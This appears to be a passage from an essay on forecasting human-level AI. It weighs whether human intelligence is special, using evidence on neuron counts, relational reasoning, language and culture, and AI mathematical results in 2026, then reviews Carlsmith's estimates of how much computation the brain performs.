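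Whether human intelligence differs in kind matters for the discoverability claim. If it differs mainly in quantity, engineers who keep enlarging AI systems have some reason to expect those systems to match it. If it depends on a special mechanism, a system without that mechanism might fall short at any size, and someone would have to find the mechanism or training would have to produce it.

### A scaled-up primate brain

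Much of the case for continuity comes from counting neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. The relation between a brain's mass and its number of neurons differs between orders of mammals, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, so size is a misleading guide to neuron count. Primates pack unusually many neurons into a given volume. Biologists used to compare brains by size because they assumed that all mammal brains were larger or smaller copies of one design.

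In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a new way to count brain cells, called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes the method. A researcher breaks up preserved brain tissue in a salty detergent that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. The researcher then mixes the nuclei evenly in a known volume of liquid, counts those in small samples under a microscope, and estimates the total. To find what share of the nuclei came from neurons, the researcher uses a stain that binds to a protein in neurons.

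The average human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. About 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer heavily involved in perception, planning and language. That share is ordinary for a mammal, as most have between 12% and 25%. The estimate of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a plausible range of 61 to 99 billion.

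*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. Even Goriely's lowest figure would give people about twice as many. In other respects, the human brain scales like other primate brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that it has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and that its ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere isn't the highest among primates. Herculano-Houzel suggests that our ancestors could support so many neurons because cooking let them get more energy from food.

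These results make it less likely that evolution gave people a new type of component. There was also little time for one to evolve, since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only six or seven million years ago. Breeding experiments show that selection for a bigger brain can add neurons fairly quickly. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, counted neurons in lines of guppies bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass, with a corresponding difference in the number of neurons. Earlier experiments had found cognitive differences between the same lines.

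But neuron counts don't show how the neurons connect, because the counting method destroys all the wiring. Two computers with the same number of transistors can run different programs. The total can't matter most, either. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. She therefore puts more weight on the cortex, where people have roughly three times as many neurons as elephants. That seems reasonable, but it means the arrangement of neurons matters as well as their number.

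A difference in quantity can also change what a system can do. A calculator without enough memory to hold an intermediate result can't do long division, but with slightly more memory it can. So the human brain could be an enlarged primate brain and still do things no other primate brain can.

### "Darwin's mistake"

In *Darwin's mistake*, the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that human and animal brains are biologically continuous, but argue that the minds are not. They attribute the difference to the human ability to reason about relations as a "physical symbol system" does. This is the early AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's term for a system that stores symbols and combines them according to rules. Such a system can represent both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" if it can represent either, because the two sentences contain the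 same symbols in different roles. People can also compare relations, as when they see that a puppy is to a dog as a kitten is to a cat.

Psychologists test a simple version of this by showing an animal a pair of identical shapes, AA, and letting it choose between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, which has nothing in common with AA except that its two shapes match. Many animals find this very hard. Pigeons can learn to tell a display of sixteen identical icons from a display of sixteen different ones, but they do much worse with only two icons. They may be responding to how varied the display looks, without any concept of sameness.

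Penn and colleagues think this gap runs through nearly every domain of cognition and is too deep for language or culture alone to explain. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, replies that the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a series of small steps between chimpanzees and ourselves. These extinctions would explain today's gap without a sudden jump in evolution, though they do not make the gap any smaller.

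Another possibility is that the animals lack the right upbringing. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals might do better with the same experiences. In 2015, Wasserman and three Russian colleagues reported that two hooded crows, which they had trained only to match identical items, passed the AA test without any training on relations. Two crows are a small sample, and the test is far easier than drawing an analogy between an atom and the solar system. Still, the result suggests that at least the simpler forms of relational reasoning are not exclusively human.

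Even if Penn and colleagues are completely right, their theory is compatible with the deflationary view. A physical symbol system is a type of computer, and they claim that human brains come closer than animal brains to doing what computers do. They look for the mechanism in models that combine neural networks with symbols. In the subtitle of *Darwin's triumph* (2008), their reply to critics, they promise to explain human uniqueness "without a deus ex machina". In 2023 Holyoak and two other psychologists found that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of a set of analogy problems. Other researchers then found that it did much worse on unfamiliar versions, such as letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. The first result was still a surprise for anyone who had expected a network trained to predict text to be no better at analogies than nonhuman animals.

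### Language and accumulated knowledge

Language is a more familiar candidate for the special ingredient. Many animals communicate, but no other species is known to combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences about absent, past or imaginary things. Pothos and Widdows review much evidence that animals are clever in other ways. Chimpanzees shape tools for catching termites, sometimes before they start to use them, which suggests they have the finished form in mind. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects. Pothos and Widdows find no evidence that any animal does science, but conclude that people differ from other animals mostly in what they have achieved. They think complex language, especially in written form, is the one essential ingredient that animals obviously lack.

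They regard this as a reason to reject a difference in kind. But language is a large exception. If it makes science and technology possible, then someone who grants that only people have it has accepted most of what believers in human uniqueness claim.

The argument from culture is that people use language to learn from the previous generation and add to what it knew, so they routinely use tools and ideas that nobody could have invented alone. Psychologists call this cumulative culture. Animals also have traditions, and in 2024 experimenters found that bumblebees and chimpanzees can learn from a trained companion a skill they fail to work out for themselves. But nobody has seen animals accumulate improvements over many generations to anything like the extent that humans do.

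Culture makes it hard to judge how intelligent an individual human brain is. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, but people have had brains much like ours for far longer. A hunter 20,000 years ago probably had the same capacity for physics as Isaac Newton but knew none. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer therefore comes from books, schools and what other people know.

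This is encouraging for anyone trying to build AGI, because a machine does not have to recreate that history. Language models became fluent by learning from an enormous share of what people have written. Whatever made language difficult for other animals did not prevent neural networks from learning it from examples. But people produced those examples, so we can't infer from the models' success whether a population of machines could have built up a culture from nothing.

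### Answers to human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares people with machines and gives a different account of what is distinctive about human thought. He treats many of its features as solutions to problems that arise because people have limited time, a single brain, and no way to copy its contents to anyone else.

People have to learn from little data. They can't wait for thousands of examples before recognising a danger such as a tiger, and even a whole lifetime is less than a million hours. Learning from so little requires strong inductive biases. AI developers can usually collect more data instead. GPT-3, the leading language model when Griffiths was writing, learned from more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). He calculates that someone talking without a break at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000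 years to say that much.

The brain's processing power is also fixed, and Griffiths thinks this is why people break problems into parts. Mathematicians have used computers to prove that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take around 50 because they work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, using methods that fit in a short booklet. A system with enough computing power could plan the whole solution without intermediate goals. Go experts have found some moves by Go-playing programs alien for much the same reason, as they could not identify any goal the moves were working towards.

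Finally, people can't transfer memories directly, so they share what they know through language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals. But engineers can copy everything one machine has learned to another.

On this account, a machine that lacks some human traits might not need them. Griffiths expects AI to have a different "flavor" of intelligence from ours, and to be most like us where it faces the same limits. Examples include cosmology, where data is scarce, and software that has to adapt quickly to a new user.

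Machines have limits too, which weakens the contrast. Computing costs money, and current AI systems do break problems into steps and divide work among several agents that send each other messages. Griffiths also acknowledges that all three limits apply to other animals, so these limits alone can't explain why people developed grammar and universities and chimpanzees didn't. His theory explains how people differ from machines more convincingly than how they differ from apes.

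### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He said people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they don't have the memory to search through many lines of play. Meanwhile, robots still can't do what any cat can. This pattern, in which things people find intellectually hard are easy for computers and vice versa, is known as Moravec's paradox.

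Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", which in theory can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

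A counting argument supports LeCun if "general" means able to do any task. The simplest kind of task is to look at 100 yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets of facts, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and each could have either answer, so there are 2 to the power of 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> different tasks. If a full description of a brain takes 10<sup>16</sup> bits, there are at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>16</sup> different brains, and the tasks that any of them could do are a vanishingly small fraction of the total. But the same is true of every machine anyone could build, so this kind of specialisation does not distinguish people from machines.

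Hassabis is right that people are approximate Turing machines in the sense that anyone with a pencil and enough paper can follow a table of rules, such as the one for addition. A cheap laptop can do this too, so it is a low bar for general intelligence. The claim that people can learn anything computable is much stronger than the claim that they can follow any given rules, and "enough time" could mean longer than the age of the universe. The comparison supports the claim that AGI is possible, but it isn't evidence about whether we can afford to build it or discover how.

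Part of the disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun compares human abilities with every conceivable task, while Hassabis compares them with what our ancestors' lives demanded, so both can be right. LeCun more or less confirmed this in a follow-up when he objected to using "general" for human-level ability, as Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* reports.

For forecasting, the important question is which methods could produce human-level AI. According to Fast Company (2025), LeCun thinks training on text will not, because coping with the real world takes far richer training data than words. He called people who expect AGI within a year or two delusional. Hassabis is more optimistic about large AI models in general, but at Davos in January 2026 he said that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both men doubted that language models alone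 would reach it (Fortune, 2026).

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has long been a favourite example of what only people can do, but within months of that exchange AI systems were solving famous open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July AI had made significant autonomous contributions to mathematical research. One was on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that almost no forecaster had expected anything like this so soon.

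On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so the model was not solving problems by trying every possibility. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement, so the model was not succeeding mainly by finding exceptions.

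The October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows a larger error, *x* to some fixed power between ½ and 1. Human experts have worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

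On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge had steered the search, starting from a simpler version of the problem, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

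Claude's next major result depended less on human direction. The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, rules that move every point of a space in a regular way. In three dimensions, every such rule keeps some line or plane within itself, as a rotation does with its axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar is always true in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with ordinary notions of length and angle. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three independent checking programs, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

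By early December, AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that this has no precedent in the history of science. The closest comparison djbinder offers is the experience of professional Go players after AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players. But Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, while no one can be the first to prove a theorem that a person or an AI has already proved.

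### Which claims of uniqueness survive

These results refute the claim that only people can do original mathematics at the highest level. They also refute the broader claim that long chains of abstract, relational reasoning require a human brain. Producing such reasoning is about as direct a test as mathematics can provide of the ability that Penn and colleagues singled out.

It is partly true that AI systems only recombine human ideas, but the same can be said of a great deal of excellent human work. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, replacing a curved space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. He also cites the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and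 again.

Explanation is a better candidate for something people still do best. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, complained in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Riemann proof does nothing to answer the question "why?". Claude's attempts to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must by definition give people understanding. That is a defensible view of what mathematics is for, but the hypothesis is still proved. The objection also applies poorly to the other results, because people have unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument about invariant subspaces.

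The results also don't cover Hassabis's example. People chose all the problems, and nothing in the list resembles inventing chess or founding a new branch of mathematics that others find worth pursuing.

They also do not show that machines can learn from as little data as people can. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and GPT-3's training text contained thousands of times more. Griffiths suggests that evolution does for people what this initial training does for a language model. But the human genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, so evolution can pass on good inductive biases but not a library's worth of information. People still seem to learn more efficiently, in a way that AI researchers have not matched. For a forecaster, machines' need for more data only adds to the cost of training where data is plentiful, but it is a real obstacle where data is scarce.

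Physical skill is the other large exception, since proving theorems doesn't require it. Progress in mathematics doesn't weaken LeCun's remark about cats, and text probably contains little of the knowledge needed to cross a cluttered room. How much this matters depends on the forecast. A machine could do nearly all *cognitive* tasks, and so count as AGI, without being able to load a dishwasher, but a forecast of when machines will replace plumbers has to account for physical skill.

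## How much computation does a human brain do?

A computer that could do everything a brain does might still cost too much to build. To judge whether we could afford one, forecasters need at least a rough estimate of how much computation it would have to do. A single modern AI chip is fast enough if matching the brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but a company would need about two billion of those chips if it takes 10<sup>25</sup>.

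*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is one of the most thorough attempts to estimate the brain's computation. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He warns that these experts may lean towards low estimates.

He was estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software, which is different from the number needed to simulate a brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating every molecule in the brain in real time would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s, but most of that computation would model chemistry that may have no bearing on thought. When you multiply two large numbers in your head, you use many neurons for several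 seconds. Simulating all those neurons would take an enormous amount of arithmetic, while a chip can multiply the numbers with one FLOP.

Carlsmith compares his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might convince you that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but you wouldn't learn whether a better design would need only 10,000. Similarly, studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

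### Counting spikes

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which is to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what they achieve together. A neuron communicates by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to its junctions, called synapses, with other neurons. Each spike that arrives at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or "weight". If the voltage gets high enough, the receiving neuron fires a spike of its own.

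A neuron's internal processes can affect behaviour only through the signals it sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out everything else, including most of the chemistry. This gives a simple formula for the brain's computation in FLOP per second: the number of synapses, times the average number of spikes each one receives per second, times the FLOP needed to model one arriving spike.

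| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at all synapses per second | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

If we take the middle of each range, 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses each receive a spike every three seconds, and each spike requires 10 FLOP. That comes to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

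The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, which used 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Individual neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. His best estimate of the cortical average was 0.16 spikes per second. Laboratory recordings tend to give higher rates, partly because researchers are more likely to notice neurons that fire often.

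The low value of one FLOP per spike is enough to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, because one study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. The high value of 100 allows for more complicated processes. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, counts 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning.

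A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to check each neuron many times a second. One simplified model of a neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the same number of neurons. Carlsmith thinks many computational neuroscientists would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary. Both totals are within the range in the table.

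Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second. That is 450 times the low estimate and more than four times the middle one, and 23 B200s would cover the high estimate. When Carlsmith was writing, Nvidia's V100 could do about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and cost around $10,000.

The weakness of this method is that nobody knows which details matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020, no simulation behaved like a real worm across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle was limited knowledge of what each neuron does rather than a shortage of FLOP/s, since any laptop can run 302 simple model neurons.

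### What could push the figure up

The table assumes that modeling a synapse takes no computation between spikes. Some simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, that takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. The extra computation is probably avoidable, because a program can skip any synapse that isn't transmitting or changing weight, but current AI chips are not very good at skipping.

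A more serious objection concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its input. In the simple model, dendrites only pass signals on to the cell body, but real dendrites can also combine signals along the way and produce their own spikes. To illustrate how much computation this might add, suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and a computer uses 1 FLOP to add each input and 10 FLOP to calculate how strongly the neuron responds to the sum. One pass takes 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, and the computer calculates a similar response for each branch before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP.

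That increase is small, but the comparison assumes that the computer was already adding up every input at every step. If it handles inputs only when spikes arrive, the branches add a much larger share of the computation. With 100 branches on each neuron and 10 FLOP per branch every millisecond, simulating the whole brain's dendrites alone takes 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Evidence for a higher figure came in 2020 from David Beniaguev and two colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict when a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron would fire. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. Multiplying that by 100 billion neurons gives 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, about two million times the middle estimate. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor from the model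 neuron, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

Beniaguev and his colleagues thought a smaller network might well do the full job too. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues confirmed this by matching the same model neuron with a network that was structured more like a neuron and had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. If a computer uses each of those numbers once per millisecond, the total for the brain is around 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. That is still 20 times the top of the range in the table, but a thousandth of the earlier figure.

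Even this may be too high, because predicting exactly what a system does can take much more computation than the system itself could usefully do. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane might require a supercomputer, even though you couldn't use the hurricane in place of one.

Learning requires additional computation because synaptic weights change with experience. Nobody knows the brain's learning rule, so the best available guide is how much computation proposed rules need. The usual method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A more elaborate theory, in which each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by as much as 30. Both fit within the allowance of 100 FLOP per spike. Learning would need far more than that only if the brain made computationally intensive adjustments continuously,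 whether or not spikes were arriving. At 10 FLOP per synapse per millisecond, learning would take 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and change how whole groups of cells behave. These signals clearly affect thought and mood, but most are slow and imprecise, so modeling them should take little computation. For example, a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of the hormone oxytocin. If every neuron in the brain released a packet of something similar every three seconds, and each packet took 10,000 FLOP to model because it reached so many cells, modeling them all would take about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, a third of the middle estimate. The neuroscientist Eve Marder cautions that slow and fast processes in the brain interact, so a model may not be able to treat them separately. Non-neuronal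 cells called glia may also process information. They are about as numerous as neurons, so if each takes as much computation to model as a neuron, including them would double the total.

Memory also affects how many chips you need, though it doesn't change the FLOP/s. At one byte per synapse, the brain's weights would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 holds about 0.19 terabytes, so storage would take 500 to 5,000 chips, even though a fraction of one chip could do the arithmetic in the middle estimate. The chips must also fetch each weight before using it. In the middle estimate, this means moving 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second, which would take about 13 B200s under ideal conditions.

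An AI that doesn't copy the brain may need much less memory than this. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China released in 2024, contains 671 billion adjustable numbers. At one byte each, these fit in the memory of four B200s. The model stores far more facts than any person knows, but it lacks many of the brain's other abilities.

### What could bring it down

Counting a machine's parts can greatly overestimate how much it computes. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the mechanistic method to the V100 chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and a clock that ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. One multiplication takes thousands of transistors, so modelling each transistor separately takes far more computation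 than the chip performs.

Single neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by using many to represent the same thing. One study found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten independent dimensions. A computer that could track those ten dimensions directly would need far less than 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Evolution was also limited to slow components that grow from a single cell and run on very little power, and it could never start again with a new design. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, and later work on dendrites supports him.

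### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Researchers measure how much computation the computer uses for that job and scale up to the whole brain, so they don't have to decide which biological details matter.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on whether there was an edge or some movement in one small patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he assumed that the retina did this ten times a second, since people cannot tell separate images apart much faster than that. The retina's total is then

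1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second.

The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina, a ratio Moravec rounded to 100,000. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by this ratio gives 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second for the whole brain, a tenth of the middle estimate from counting spikes. The rough agreement is encouraging because Moravec's method doesn't depend on synapse counts or firing rates.

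But the answer depends on whether you scale up by neurons or by synapses. The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, so the same starting point can give anything from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. Moravec also left out a lot of what the retina does, such as adapting to different light levels, anticipating the path of moving objects, and signaling when something expected fails to appear. More recent neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina use about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the whole retina, by Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate. Scaling those up gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> for the brain. Such networks may be larger than they need to be, as the first network for the model neuron was.

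Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, at ten images per second, needs 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. He supposed that this job takes up about 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that a program would need 100 times more computation to match human vision in other respects, such as coping with odd angles and unfamiliar scenes. That gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. He says these inputs are largely made up, and there may be no correct figure for the share of the brain that such a program replaces.

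Language models offer a broader comparison with the brain than anything available in 2020. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token it produces, at about two FLOP per parameter. At 50 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone can speak, it uses under 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, less than the low end of the mechanistic range. Nobody knows what fraction of a brain such a model replaces, but it is evidence that much writing, programming and question answering doesn't take an extraordinary rate of computation.

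### Comparing communication

Much of what computers and brains do is move information around. If researchers can measure how much information moves within the brain, they might infer its computing power from the usual ratio of computation to communication in computers. Carlsmith calls this the communication method and discusses it only briefly.

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) describes an estimate from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, based on a standard test for supercomputers. In the test, the machine searches a huge network of points joined by lines, and its score is the number of lines it follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). The test can't be run on a brain, but the brain is itself a network, with neurons as the points and synapses as the lines. Grace multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by 0.1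 to 2 spikes per second and got between 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so by this estimate the brain's performance was between roughly equal to Sequoia's and about thirty times better.

AI Impacts also found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the same ratio holds for the brain, its computing power is between 10<sup>16</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

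This estimate is a less independent check than it appears, because it starts by multiplying synapses by firing rate, as the mechanistic method does. It adds only a multiplier of about 500, which reflects how engineers happened to balance arithmetic and data movement in supercomputers around 2015. AI chips do much more arithmetic for each byte they move, so using their ratio would give a higher figure for the brain without any new evidence about brains.

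The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested comparing the brain with a single chip instead. He assumes that a spike carries about 10 bits. That is near the upper limit, according to a formula in *Information processing in living systems* (2014). For a neuron that fires *r* times a second, with spikes timed to a precision of Δτ seconds, the limit is about

log<sub>2</sub>(*e* / *r*Δτ) bits per spike, where *e* is about 2.718.

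If a neuron spikes once per second and its timing is precise to 3 milliseconds, each spike could carry 9.8 bits, though real spikes may carry less. Christiano estimates that the brain moves about 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second over short distances and 10<sup>9</sup> over long ones. A V100 moves 10 times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If evolution and the chip's designers were about equally good at balancing communication and arithmetic, the brain would do no more than the V100's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. But the same reasoning applied to memory, where the brain is thousands of times better than a V100, would suggest that the brain does more.

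### Ten bits per second

A much smaller number that has recently attracted attention is the rate at which people produce information, only about 10 bits per second. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found this rate by surveying many human activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how quickly a person selects among a task's possible outcomes. In typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not count.

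A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit on average, because a reader can usually guess what comes next, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order in tasks that use different senses and skills, including feats of memory.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that the brain works faster than this, arguing that the figure leaves out the rapid and largely unconscious control of the body. The objection is fair, since someone running over rough ground makes many small muscle adjustments that affect the outcome. It applies less to typing or speech, where the low rate seems about right.

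A short answer can take a huge amount of computation, so we can't infer from either side's figure how much computation goes on inside the brain. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Each prime is about 400 bits long, so at 10 bits per second a person could type one out in 40 seconds. A chess player's move likewise conveys only a few bits, however long the player spent thinking.

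### An upper bound, and the cost of a brain's worth of computing

Carlsmith's remaining approach, the limit method, starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second at body temperature. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, so a perfectly efficient conventional computer with the brain's power supply could do about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

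This bound isn't a strict ceiling on how much the brain computes, because in principle a computer can do long calculations while erasing hardly any bits. Most of the experts who discussed the point with Carlsmith doubted that the brain does this. A single spike in the cortex also uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so the bound depends partly on how wasteful brain cells are.

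In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is required. Experts have reached no consensus, and the six orders of magnitude between those figures roughly indicate the uncertainty. Evidence since 2020 makes the lower figure seem somewhat more likely to be enough, because the strongest argument for a very high figure now supports one a thousand times lower, and language models can do a lot with relatively little computation.

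Large companies can afford even the upper figure of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. It would take about 220,000 B200s, and companies have already built data centres on that scale, although using one to replace a single office worker would make no economic sense. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the arithmetic costs less than a human salary.

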